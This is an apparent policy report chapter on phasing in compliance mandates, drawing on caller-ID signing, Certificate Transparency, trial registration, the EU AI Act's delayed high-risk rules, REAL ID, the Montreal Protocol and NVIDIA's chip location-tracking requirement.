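
TransNexus, which sells software to phone companies, measures how many of the calls its customers receive from other companies arrive signed. Its *June 2021 STIR/SHAKEN statistics* (2021) put the share at about 3 per cent in March and April 2021. Its *Are SHAKEN and robocall mitigation preventing robocalls?* gives 15 per cent for July, the first full month after the deadline. *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025) puts the share at only 38 per cent. The latest figure, in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August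 2026* (2026), is 54.8 per cent, the company's highest on record and up from 42.7 per cent in March. TransNexus does not explain the jump, and since its figures cover only its own customers, some of it could come from changes in whose calls they receive.

Older parts of the phone network are the main obstacle. A call's signature travels only over networks that use internet technology, so an older network anywhere on the route removes it. If a call crosses three networks and each has an 80 per cent chance of being modern, the signature survives only about half the time. According to TNS (2026), another supplier to the industry, 85 per cent of calls between the seven largest carriers were signed in 2025, against 17.5 per cent between smaller ones. The FCC concluded in *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2025) that the loss of signatures on older networks often cancels out the value of other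 companies' spending on signing.

The commission also tied market access to the wrong condition. Phone companies may accept calls only from companies that have filed in an FCC database, where each one declares whether it signs calls and how it fights illegal ones. Signing is a general duty but not a condition of access, so a company that has filed can still send unsigned calls. In May 2026 the commission proposed making companies block unsigned calls that reach them over internet networks, except those involving public safety (FCC, *Call Authentication Trust Anchor*, 2026).

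The existing gate can be powerful when the commission closes it. In November 2026 the commission cut off eight companies that had failed to help trace illegal calls, and every other company had two days to stop accepting their traffic, according to Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026). But somebody first had to trace the calls and document the failures, and a good gate makes that kind of inspection unnecessary.

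### When gatekeepers succeed

| | Gatekeeper | What it controls | Tool on the start date | Cost of complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trial registration** | A group of leading medical journals | Publication that researchers want for their careers | A free register, five years old | Filling in a form |
| **Legal Entity Identifier** | EU regulators, through investment firms | Trading on European markets | Codes available, but many clients still without one | A fee and some paperwork |
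| **Certificate Transparency** | One dominant browser | A website that opens without a warning | Logs that Chrome had used for three years | Nothing for most sites; new software for authorities |
| **Caller-identity signing** | Every phone company, under FCC rules | Delivery of calls | Standards that worked only on newer networks | A yearly fee; for some, a new network |

**There should be few gatekeepers.** Google could decide alone what Chrome would accept. The editors had to agree with one another, but they were few enough to do so. A rule that phone companies must refuse one another's calls relies on thousands of gatekeepers, and each loses traffic when it refuses a call. For AI measures, the most likely gatekeepers are a dominant chipmaker such as NVIDIA, which already sets conditions for its partners, and a large state such as China, which requires a filing before a model can be released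 to the public.

**Adopters must value the access they could lose.** Chrome's mildest penalty was to hide a company's name, and earlier research suggested that users might not notice. The penalty apparently didn't worry Verizon's certificate business much. Between 2015 and mid-2018, it issued 8,556 premium certificates and left the receipts out of 8,550 of them. Few authorities could have been so lax if Chrome had blocked the websites instead.

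The tool needed to comply should work by the start date, because a gatekeeper has to back down if it requires something no one can obtain. The journals could point to a register that was already open. When the phone rules took effect, there was no approved method for signing calls on older networks, and Congress had to exempt those networks until there was one.

Companies are less tempted to evade a market-access requirement when compliance is cheap. The fee for signing calls is a minor obstacle, ranging from $450 a year for the smallest companies to $97,500 for the largest, according to STI-GA (2026), the industry body that runs the system. Replacing an old network costs far more. Law360's *Rural Telecom Providers Worried Over IP Transition Costs* reports that rural carriers told the FCC they support the change but cannot bear a disproportionate share of its cost while larger carriers benefit.

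When gatekeepers refuse access, they also risk users ignoring the refusal or switching to a competitor. Users clicked past about half of Chrome's warnings about missing receipts, compared with 28 per cent of certificate warnings in general. One user complained on a help forum that they had to download another browser and were starting to like it. Google limited this risk by applying the final requirement only to new certificates. Older ones expired within a few years, so the exempt group disappeared by itself. AI chips have no expiry date, so an exemption for chips already in use would last much longer.

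### How failure shows

Counts of registrations or signatures can rise while the records stay poor. Drug companies and other industry sponsors registered 2,670 trials between May and October 2005, and Zarin and colleagues found that 24 per cent of the entries left blank the primary outcome, the main result a trial is meant to measure. A sponsor that does not name it in advance can choose whichever result looks best. By October, Novartis had completed one key field only 3 per cent of the time and Merck 20 per cent, according to a journal editorial quoted by HealthDay. Many competitors always filled it in, so it can't have been very difficult. Merck answered that it had registered all its trials from the second phase onwards, which did not address the editors' complaint about missing information.

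The problem continued in trials that the editors' own journals published in the first two and a half years of the rule. *Completeness and Changes in Registered Data and Reporting Bias* reports that more than a third of these trials still lacked outcome information in the proper fields at their last update before publication. If editors check only for a registration number, sponsors can satisfy them with an incomplete entry. A register can prevent blanks by refusing to save an incomplete form, but sponsors may then enter something vague.

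A field can also contain a valid but misleading entry. ESMA's relief allowed trading venues to enter their own LEI in place of a foreign issuer's, which passed the software's checks but identified the wrong company. On the phone network, Haraburda (2026) reports in *What Telco Must Do Next on STIR/SHAKEN* that as much as 13 per cent of traffic from invalid numbers carried an A grade in 2025. Among the ten signing companies with the highest share of robocalls, 71 per cent of signed calls had an A in August 2026. The grades are still somewhat informative, because robocalls made up 1.6 per cent of A-grade calls and 7.8 per cent of C-grade calls.

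Late filing does little harm in some systems but defeats the purpose of others. Google announced its condition for premium certificates in September 2013, but most authorities began adding receipts only in the last month before it took effect in January 2015. That didn't matter much, because a receipt works just as well if the authority prepared late. But a trial register can't serve its purpose if researchers register an outcome after seeing the results. In the editors' journals, 17 per cent of trials made a substantive change to their primary outcome between registration and publication. In the original LEI test, the system guarded against late filing simply by comparing the date of the code with the date of the trade.

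Exemptions are dangerous when a firm can keep one by doing nothing. A phone company can avoid signing calls on its old equipment indefinitely by not replacing it. Companies have also claimed exemptions that do not fit. In 2026 the FCC found 338 filings, 3.2 per cent of the database, in which companies claimed they could not get the credential for signing but did not properly explain why. In 272 of these, the company gave a reason that belonged to a different exemption.

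Chrome's exemption for older premium certificates was even broader at first, covering more than 70 per cent of connections that used such certificates. But Google had closed the list of exempt certificates in advance to any not in the logs by January 1, 2015. The share fell to about 7 per cent within a year, and Google removed the list in June 2017.

People can also avoid a condition of market access by going to a market that doesn't impose it. Researchers whose unregistered trials the leading journals would refuse could submit them elsewhere, and one later study found that 39 per cent of published trials in a large medical database appeared to be unregistered. Another found that 28 per cent were unregistered even in the ten general and specialist journals with the highest impact, so editors at some leading journals either had no registration rule or did not apply it.

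TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* suggests that some phone companies evade the scheme in a subtler way, by deliberately routing calls through older networks to remove their own signatures, so that nobody can trace the calls back to them. This would help to explain why the share of calls arriving signed fell to an 18-month low in September 2025, even as membership grew. More than 550 companies gained authority to sign that year, most of them between June and September, after the FCC required companies to use their own certificates. An official who looked only at the list of members would have wrongly concluded that the scheme was doing well.

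### The accountability of private gatekeepers

Google had no public mandate to set rules for the web, and a website owner who disagreed with them could complain only to Google. Its policy also required every certificate to have a receipt from at least one log that Google ran and one that it did not. This was sensible, because an attacker would have to corrupt two organisations to hide a bad certificate, but it made Google's own service indispensable.

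Google did have to take some account of others, because users could switch browsers and certificate authorities had enough influence to be worth consulting. In April 2017, after a two-day meeting with authorities, log operators and others, Google moved the final deadline from October 2017 to April 2018, according to The SSL Store's *Chrome Delays Certificate Transparency Requirement to 2018* (2017). This accountability is weak because it protects parties that Google needs and does little for a small website.

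The phone industry has more formal safeguards. STI-GA publishes its policies, has a complaint form, and can restore companies that it has removed. In 2025 its administrator withdrew credentials from 99 companies that had not paid their fees, and reinstated 40 after they paid. When the FCC ordered the removal of more than 2,000 filings from its database, STI-GA checked for companies that had merged or refiled under another name before acting. By the end of the year, only seven companies had lost their credentials because of the FCC's order.

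But STI-GA's board consists of representatives of the industry it governs, and STI-GA published a conflict-of-interest policy only in August 2025, seven years after it was created. A private gatekeeper should at least publish its conditions well in advance, give reasons for each refusal and allow appeals to someone outside the company. Appeals matter most when the gatekeeper also competes with the firms it can exclude, as a chipmaker with its own cloud business does.

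### Fixing a weak standard in place

Critics also worry that mandates preserve whatever standard exists when the rule starts. Under the phone rules, for example, the legal minimum for the first companies covered was the set of standards in force on March 31, 2020. A company that met those versions had no legal reason to adopt anything better. The standard's biggest weakness, that it works only on internet networks, was known when Congress wrote the standard into law.

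A rule can avoid most of this by setting a minimum and leaving the details to a document that somebody can revise. The phone industry has kept updating its standards. The medical editors began with a short list of required information and later adopted the World Health Organization's 20 items. Chrome has kept its requirement for certificates issued after April 2018, but Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency* now describes a newer design for the logs alongside the original one.

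This flexibility makes the accountability problem worse, because a gatekeeper can change a standard to favour itself as easily as it can improve it. Frequent revision also causes difficulties for everybody who builds on the standard. STI-GA spent much of 2025 specifying how phone companies in Canada and elsewhere could automatically check American signatures, and reports that changes to the underlying standard made this harder.

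## Choosing the order of steps and the start dates

ESMA and Google had to give firms more time, so even a powerful gatekeeper can misjudge when firms will be ready. It can lower that risk by starting with volunteers, large firms or new products, and by asking for reports before it imposes fines. Each of these choices makes the start easier but leaves some firms outside the rule for a while.

### Whom to cover first

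A voluntary phase reveals faults while they are still easy to fix, as the seismic experts' trials did. But the results may look too good, because the firms that volunteer are mostly those that find adoption easy. If adoption costs range from 5 to 60, a planner learns little about the firms at 60 from a pilot with the firms at 5. The planner should recruit a few reluctant firms too, and pay them if necessary. Announcing the date of the later duty before the pilot begins also helps, because firms may otherwise stay away for fear that a successful pilot will be used to argue for a duty.

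Starting with the largest firms brings many chips under the rule quickly. Suppose that, of 100 cloud firms, the five largest own half of all AI chips and the next 15 own another 30 per cent. A duty on those 20 firms then covers four-fifths of the chips. That may be enough for a regulator that wants to know who could train a very large model, but not for the customs officer in the earlier example, for whom an unlisted chip would still have only a 5 per cent chance of being smuggled. Someone could also hide a large job by splitting it among small firms. The rule should therefore state from the outset when small firms must comply, even if that date is years away.

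A rule is easier to apply to new products than to old ones because designers can build the required feature in. Exempting old products matters less as new ones outnumber them. If the number of AI chips in use doubles every year, the chips exempt when the rule takes effect will make up at most an eighth of the total three years later, though there may still be enough of them to do harm.

If officials collect reports for a year before fining anyone, they learn what a normal report looks like, and firms can correct honest mistakes. The EU did this with general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), developers' duties began on August 2, 2025, but fines became possible only a year later. Firms may file carelessly during that first year, but knowing when fines will start gives them a reason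 to improve.

### Europe's missing standards

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were harder to introduce. They cover AI used in areas such as recruitment, education, border control and critical infrastructure, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. The rules were due to apply to the first group on August 2, 2026, and to the second a year later.

The Act sets broad requirements and relies on technical standards for the detail engineers need to meet them. If a company follows a standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, the authorities presume that it meets the matching requirement. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, for these standards in May 2023. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, they missed the first deadline in April 2025 and a second in August 2025.

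That October, the two bodies adopted emergency measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. One was to have a small group finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). According to the law firm CMS, several members of the technical committee warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

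Governments were late too. Only eight of the 27 member states had fully designated their authorities by March 2026, according to *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape* by DQS, a certification firm. The Commission missed its February 2, 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk (Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*). It did not open a consultation on a draft until May, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*.

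### A fixed date or a trigger

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (November 2025) proposed to start the duties when firms had what they needed to comply. The duties would have begun six months after the Commission confirmed that enough standards, specifications or guidelines were available for the first group, and 12 months after for the second. If the Commission never confirmed this, they would have begun anyway, on December 2, 2027 for the first group and August 2, 2028 for the second.

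Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, argued that support had to be in place before the rules applied and that delaying them was not a retreat (TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*). Small firms had the most to gain from waiting for that support, since they can least afford lawyers to interpret a vague law. Niestadt (2026) reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that SMEunited, which represents small firms, wanted the dates linked to standards and official guidance. Two telecoms associations wanted a full year between the standards and the duties.

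The objection to the trigger was that nobody could plan around it. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* called it a moving target, because the Commission could decide at any time that the tools were adequate and give some firms only six months' notice. Germany agreed that standards were indispensable but thought a flexible date would prolong the uncertainty. If the trigger stayed, Germany wanted clear criteria for "adequate" and a say for member states, according to the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026). CCIA Europe, a technology trade group, also preferred fixed dates.

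A trigger can also encourage delay. Companies' employees help write technical standards, so if a duty cannot start until a standard is finished, a company that dislikes the duty has a reason to let the drafting drag on. The Commission's final dates limited this danger by capping how long slow drafting could postpone the duty.

Austria instead proposed starting the duties on time and postponing only the penalties. Authorities could have given guidance and asked for corrections until the penalties began. But many countries had no authority to do this, and firms would have had a legal duty without knowing how to meet it.

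Parliament backed fixed dates by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions (European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*). The final law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), kept only the Commission's two latest dates. It took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first duties would have begun (Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). By then, any firm that had prepared for the original date had spent its money 16 months earlier than necessary.

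The two designs differ less than the debate suggests. Both had the same latest dates, so the trigger could have made the duties start earlier but not later. Most of the standards are still missing in December 2026, so if the Commission had waited for them, the first group's duties could not have started before June 2027, six months ahead of the fixed date.

Neither design covers the case where the standards are still missing when the date arrives. The original Act also had fixed dates and depended on standards being ready. The new law requires the Commission to have support in place "in due time", but the duties start even if it doesn't.

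So far only one standard, EN 18286, is ready. It covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first of a suite. The others were still in development in October 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service.

After a standard is published, the Commission has to check it against the Act before citing it (European Commission's *General FAQ*). For EN 18286, this took about three months, from adoption on July 12 to citation on October 14, by the dates in Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Denmark had asked for the guidance on classification to be issued at least six months before the duties begin. If firms need the same notice of standards, the Commission must cite the rest by June 2, 2027, and the standards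 bodies must finish them by early March, which is three months away as of December 5, 2026.

Postponement helps some people and harms others. Niestadt reports that the Commission estimated the new timeline would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. The Commission did no separate impact assessment, which might have compared these savings with the harm to people such as job applicants whom a faulty system rejects. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, was among those that objected to the delay.

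A better design would probably combine the two ideas. The law would fix the start date and require someone other than the drafters to check six months earlier whether the standards are ready. If they are not, the filing and record-keeping duties would still start on time, but the law would delay fines for breaking the unfinished parts by a period set in advance.

### The reward for launching early

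The amended Act also has a grace period for high-risk systems already on sale. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a system before the duties begin, it can keep selling units of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design.

A company that sells the first copy of its recruitment software on December 1, 2027 can sell thousands more without the paperwork or the assessment, while a company that launches similar software on December 3 has to comply from its first sale. A company that is nearly ready in the autumn of 2027 therefore has a strong reason to launch before it has finished testing.

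The grace period also discourages improvement, since a provider that redesigns its system to correct a serious fault may lose the exemption. This matters less for software that changes often, since most of it will presumably need a significant change within a few years anyway. A system inside a machine that sells unchanged for a decade could stay exempt throughout. Postponing the start date by 16 months also exempted everything that goes on sale in that time.

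Some exemption makes sense because without one, a hospital might be unable to buy a second unit of a device that it already uses safely. But the exemption does not have to be permanent. Spain objected that the exemption left older systems without effective oversight and proposed that all of them comply by August 2, 2030, the date that already applied to systems for public authorities. The European Parliament and Council of the EU set an end date for another grace period in the same law. Providers of systems that generate images, sound, video or text had to mark the output as artificial from August 2, 2026, but they had until December 2 for systems already on the market.

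If the exemption covers only systems already on sale on the day a government announces the rule, companies have no reason to rush out a launch to qualify. Google did something similar when it closed its list of exempt certificates in advance.

### REAL ID and the habit of waiting

If a government postpones a duty, firms may come to expect another postponement. Suppose complying costs a firm 30 and missing a deadline that holds would cost it 100. The firm should prepare only if it thinks the deadline is more than 30 per cent likely to hold. Its estimate may stay above 30 per cent after one postponement but fall below it after a third.

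The United States repeatedly postponed its REAL ID programme. In 2005, Congress set security standards for the driving licences and identity cards that states issue, and barred federal agencies from accepting cards that didn't meet them for purposes such as boarding a domestic flight. The ban was due to start on May 11, 2008. Many states objected to the cost or the loss of privacy, and some passed laws refusing to take part. The Department of Homeland Security moved the deadlines several times, eventually setting October 1, 2020 as the date for all air travellers. During the pandemic it moved that date to October 2021 and then to May 2023, and in December 2022 it postponed it again to May 7, 2025.

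The department said in April 2021 that 43 per cent of state licences and identity cards met the standard. By January 2024, the share was about 56 per cent, a rise of less than five percentage points a year. If a licence lasts six years, about a sixth of holders renew each year, so renewals could have added nine points in the first year if everyone had chosen the new card. Many people evidently chose the ordinary card when they renewed.

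That fits the idea that people had learned to wait, but there are other explanations. Licensing offices closed during the pandemic. Some states did not issue compliant cards until 2020, so their residents could not have got them earlier. Anyone with a passport could fly without a new licence, and people who never fly had little need for a new licence.

Figures from airport checkpoints are more informative because they count only travellers and include passports. The Transportation Security Administration, which runs the checkpoints, said in April 2025 that 81 per cent of travellers had an acceptable document. By December, seven months after enforcement began, it put the share at about 94 per cent. A deadline that people believed in probably did more in those months to get travellers to obtain acceptable documents than several years of announcements had, although there was no comparison group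 and the agency also ran a publicity campaign.

Even then, the agency let people without the right document fly after extra identity checks, and in February 2026 it began charging them $45. A fee is a milder penalty than refusing boarding, but an airport can apply it to 6 per cent of its passengers every day without causing chaos. A planner who doubts that officials will enforce a harsh penalty should choose a milder one that they will enforce.

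The programme also suggests that a postponement should come with conditions. Each REAL ID delay gave people who had done nothing as much extra time as people who had already booked an appointment, whereas ESMA limited its relief to clients who had handed over their documents.

### Start dates for agreements between states

No regulator can set a start date for sovereign states, so treaties often use a minimum-participation clause. The treaty binds its members only once it has been ratified by a set number of states, or by states that account for a set share of the activity it covers. A state can then join early without fear of being bound alone. For states with a coordination problem, this has much the same effect as Dybvig's guarantee, but nobody has to stand ready to pay.

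In theory, a very high threshold can also stop free-riding. In the earlier chip-tracking example, each party gained 70 if all joined, but 80 if it alone stayed out. If the agreement takes effect only when every party has joined, staying out leaves everyone with nothing, so each party joins to gain the 70.

However, requiring every party to ratify also gives each one a veto. Suppose 44 states must all ratify, and each is 95 per cent likely to, independently of the others. The chance that all 44 do is only about 10 per cent. If the treaty could start with any 40 of them, its chance of starting would be 93 per cent. The nuclear test-ban treaty is still not in force because it has the first kind of clause. A state that knows the treaty cannot start without it can also demand concessions for ratifying.

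The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, set a lower threshold. To take effect, it needed ratification by at least 11 parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's estimated consumption of those chemicals in 1986. It therefore could not start with only a few big users or only many small ones. According to Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, the United States had wanted 90 per cent, which other delegations feared would let Japan or the Soviet Union block the treaty.

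With a lower threshold, some states could have profited by staying out, so the negotiators added trade measures. Members had to ban imports of the chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty's start. Later steps covered exports and products such as refrigerators. Even without joining, a state could keep trading if it showed that it obeyed the same limits.

These measures gave the treaty a tipping point. When few states were members, an outsider lost few customers, but each new member closed another market to it. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that the trade measures and the threshold together turned a free-rider problem into a coordination problem. The treaty took effect on January 1, 1989, with about 30 members, which accounted for more than four-fifths of consumption. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

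Besides trade measures, other reasons were that chemical companies were developing substitutes, developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and a fund paid many of their costs from 1990. The extra years and the fund are the international equivalent of giving small firms later start dates and subsidies.

A treaty on AI chips could copy the trade measures, since few countries can make the most advanced chips and members could refuse to sell to outsiders. The measures would work less well on a state that makes its own chips. If the treaty took effect once states holding two-thirds of the world's AI chips had joined, a country with 70 per cent could bring it into force alone, so the clause would also need to set a minimum number of states. It might have to name the main rivals as states that must join first. That would give each of them a veto, but an agreement without one of them would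 be of little use to the other.

### A timetable for a registry

The timetable below is for an invented country that wants developers to register large AI models. Month 0 is the day the first duty begins, and the numbers are only examples.

| Month | Step | What must be ready | What should stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **−18** | The government announces all the dates and publishes a draft form | A law, a named authority and a budget | The authority has no staff or no legal power to collect filings |
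| **−12** | Five large developers and two small ones file voluntarily | A working website and secure storage | Testers break into the storage, or two developers describe the same test model in incompatible ways |
| **−6** | An outside auditor checks readiness | The final form and guidance | Either is unfinished |
| **0** | The largest developers must file new models | Staff to answer questions | The website fails to acknowledge more than 5 per cent of test filings within a week |
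| **6** | Fines begin, and government buyers refuse unregistered models from these developers | An appeals process; a search page for buyers | More than one complete filing in ten is still waiting for a registration number |
| **12** | Smaller developers must file new models | A shorter form and a helpline | Filing takes a small developer more than a week of staff time |
| **24** | Exemptions for older models still on sale end | A way to file with incomplete records | Buyers and regulators hardly ever consult the registry |

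A model counts as "older" if it was on sale at month −18, when the government announced the rule. A model released between then and month 0 gets no exemption, so developers gain nothing by rushing a release. They file such a model when the duty starts to apply to developers of their size.

As far as possible, each stop applies to only one step. If the appeals process is late, fines are postponed but developers keep filing. A break-in at month −12 is more serious because developers would be handing over secrets that the authority can't protect. Every later step should then wait for a repair and a second test.

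The law should set the length of any postponement in advance, for example three months, and require the authority to publish what is missing and who is responsible. After a second postponement of the same step, the government should have to ask parliament for a new date. The auditor at month −6 should not work for the authority, which would have to admit its own failure, or for the developers, who may welcome a delay.

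The last stop should be the hardest to ignore because, by month 24, the authority will have a full list, a staff and a reason to continue, even if no entry has changed a buyer's or regulator's decision. In that case, extending the duty to older models would add cost without making the registry more useful. The authority should first find out what its intended users need, and close the registry if they do not need it.

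## Getting AI chips tracked

In less than a year, NVIDIA's chip-tracking tool went from optional to required for some customers. Over the same period, Congress came close to passing a law that would make some form of tracking a condition of exporting advanced AI chips. How much either can achieve depends on location verification, or checking that a chip is where its owner says it is.

### Three ways to locate a chip

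An inspector who visits a data centre with a list of serial numbers doesn't have to check them all. If 5 per cent of the listed chips are missing, a random sample of 60 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip, whether the site should hold 2,000 chips or 200,000.

Checking a sample of chips proves little if the owner knows when the inspector is coming. Rehman objects that the Chip Security Act mentions only "periodic" inspections, and points out that nuclear inspectors rely on random or short-notice visits. Owners can also fool inspectors. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, US prosecutors accused people associated with the server maker Super Micro of helping to divert servers worth about $2.5 billion to China. The alleged scheme involved false paperwork and dummy server shells, and the real machines travelled on after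 inspections. An inspector can expose a dummy by having each sampled chip sign a random number, but only a second visit will show whether the chips have been moved since.

Video inspections take fewer people than in-person ones. But *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns that they are easier to fake, for instance with AI-generated footage.

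A certified inventory is cheaper still, because the owner counts its own chips and vouches for the result. This is reasonable for a large American cloud firm that runs its own sites and has a lot to lose by lying, but an inventory from a new shell company is much less trustworthy.

The third method is the timed signal described earlier, in which a landmark server at a known place measures how long a chip takes to return a signed answer. If the round trip takes t milliseconds and signals travel at v kilometres a millisecond, the chip is at most v × t ÷ 2 kilometres away. In optical fibre v is about 200, but a cautious regulator would use 300, the speed of light in a vacuum, because a cheat could build a faster radio link.

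A landmark server in Singapore can check on a chip that should be across the strait in Johor, in southern Malaysia, by timing its answer to a query. If the answer arrives within 6 milliseconds of the query, the chip is within 600 kilometres of the server if the signal travelled by fibre, and within 900 kilometres even if it travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. An answer from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 17 milliseconds. Because a smuggler can delay an answer but can't speed it up, a distant chip can't pass for a near one unless somebody has extracted its key.

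Every extra millisecond of delay adds 100 kilometres to the fibre distance estimate. Using more landmarks narrows the location, because the chip must lie where all their circles overlap. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the Chip Security Act, describes systems with a dozen or more landmarks. At best the method is accurate to about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), citing the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. That is accurate enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not two data centres in the same city.

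Timed signals also work only on chips that are switched on and connected. IAPS notes that the signals reveal little about chips in transit or in a warehouse, which is when a smuggler would divert them. A chip that never responds might be in a crate, in a broken server or smuggled to Shenzhen, so someone has to check in person.

Timed signals and inspections work better together. CSET compared their costs and benefits in September 2026 and found signals more cost-effective. It concluded that the best system would probably use signals everywhere and add a small number of inspections. As a hypothetical example, if each inspection cost $20,000, inspecting 200 sites would cost $4 million a round. If signals cleared 180 of those sites, inspectors could visit the other 20 and a random ten of the cleared ones, which would cut the cost of inspections to $600,000.

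The signals themselves should cost little. An earlier IAPS paper, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. That seems low for a system that has to follow up alarms in dozens of countries, and it presumably excludes the cost of inspectors. Even at 20 times the estimate, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case.

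### From an optional tool to a requirement

NVIDIA's tool, Fleet Intelligence, became public knowledge in December 2025, after the company had demonstrated it privately. NVIDIA described it as optional software that customers could install to monitor the health and inventory of their chips. TRT World reported that the tool would estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with NVIDIA's servers. According to the news site Infobae, NVIDIA confirmed that the tool could identify the country a chip was in, but did not confirm whether anyone would use it against smuggling.

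NVIDIA made the tool generally available on May 11, 2026, after testing it with early customers, including the cloud firms Lambda and IREN, and using their feedback. It published the code of the program that runs on customers' machines so that outsiders could audit it. The program can read a machine's settings but not change them, Converge Digest reports. Both decisions were sensible because some customers might suspect the tool of spying, and NVIDIA made them while customers were still free to refuse it.

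In November, NVIDIA began requiring computing providers in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official NVIDIA Cloud Partners, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Tom's Hardware. Partners get NVIDIA's public endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips. NVIDIA had not clarified whether existing partners would have to enrol to keep their status. It did not automatically receive location data from every customer using the tool.

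On November 30, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, meaning cloud firms that specialise in AI computing, to use the tool. The aim is to verify which chips these firms have and where the chips are, for audits by the US Commerce Department, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. NVIDIA will also check customers' sites after delivery.

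Voltgrid News points out that the announcement gave no start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that NVIDIA disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalty. The earlier cases suggest that both omissions matter a great deal. A neocloud in Jakarta, for example, knows it will have to enrol, but not by when or what happens if it doesn't.

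The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs. By comparison, the research group Epoch AI estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100-equivalents" to China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power for AI.

NVIDIA's figure is a number of physical chips, some of them presumably in the United States, where Lambda is based, while Epoch AI's is an amount of computing power, measured in H100s. But even if every tracked chip were worth 2.5 H100s, 100,000 of them would equal only 250,000 H100s, less than Epoch AI's lowest estimate of smuggled computing power.

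### What moved adoption

Operators probably enrolled most of the first 100,000 chips because the tool was useful. Since May, they had been able to use it to find overheating chips and idle capacity. The requirement can't explain the total, because NVIDIA announced both on the same day, and reports of the partnership condition had appeared only that month. Some operators may have enrolled to please NVIDIA, which decides who gets chips first, and outsiders couldn't tell them apart from the rest.

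Preferred supply is the stronger incentive, because it also motivates firms that don't care about monitoring. NVIDIA could measure its effect by comparing enrolment among would-be partners in Southeast Asia with enrolment among similar firms elsewhere in the weeks before the wider requirement. Like the comparison of Dutch and .com domain names described earlier, this would separate the effect of the incentive from the tool's general appeal. The incentive would weaken if chips became easy to buy.

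The threat of legislation seems to have influenced NVIDIA. In early October, the company told MIT Technology Review that the known chip smuggling was insignificant compared with the capacity China already had, Infobae reports. Epoch AI's estimates make that hard to accept. Less than two months later, NVIDIA announced the tracking requirement, three days before senators questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about export controls. A Reuters report in The Standard called the company's new openness to export limits a notable shift and suggested that the requirement could ease some lawmakers' concerns.

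There were other sources of pressure in the same weeks. The Commerce Department issued new export rules in mid-November. Huang had resigned on November 12 after reports about his relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities are investigating over suspected chip smuggling. He returned 11 days later. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Foster, the congressman who backs the Chip Security Act, said the scandal had increased his colleagues' support for the bill. Because so much happened in three weeks, nobody can tell how much the bill alone contributed.

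Still, the sequence suggests a way to get a tool adopted with little effort. Congress had to pressure only one company, which could then pressure hundreds of customers. But NVIDIA can quietly relax its own requirement once the pressure has gone. A law passed after the voluntary phase would make the requirement harder to drop and extend it to chips from other makers.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill on May 9, 2025, and House members followed on May 15, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. The bill's sponsors said the necessary technology already existed.

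By August it had become a possible addition to that year's defence bill. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), a discussion draft by a Michigan congressman, would have made the Commerce Department require location verification for exported AI chips within a year. Officials would have had to study better methods, and offer incentives such as faster licences for using them, only after that. The draft was unfinished. It required a report within one year on an assessment that officials had two years to carry out, and it still contained a drafter's question: "What is the record that is required to be maintained?"

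The version of June 28, 2026, in Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), is more careful and starts with the study.

| | August 2025 draft | June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| **First step** | The requirement itself | An assessment of methods, costs and incentives, from the day of enactment |
| **Report on which methods to use** | None before the requirement | Within 210 days |
| **Draft rule for public comment** | None specified | Within 270 days |
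| **Tracking required** | Within a year | Within a year |
| **Improved methods later** | Compulsory if officials identify any | At the department's discretion |
| **Waiver** | Only after extending US export rules to foreign chips | If tracking unduly burdens US competitiveness, conflicts with national security, and other powers have not solved the problem |

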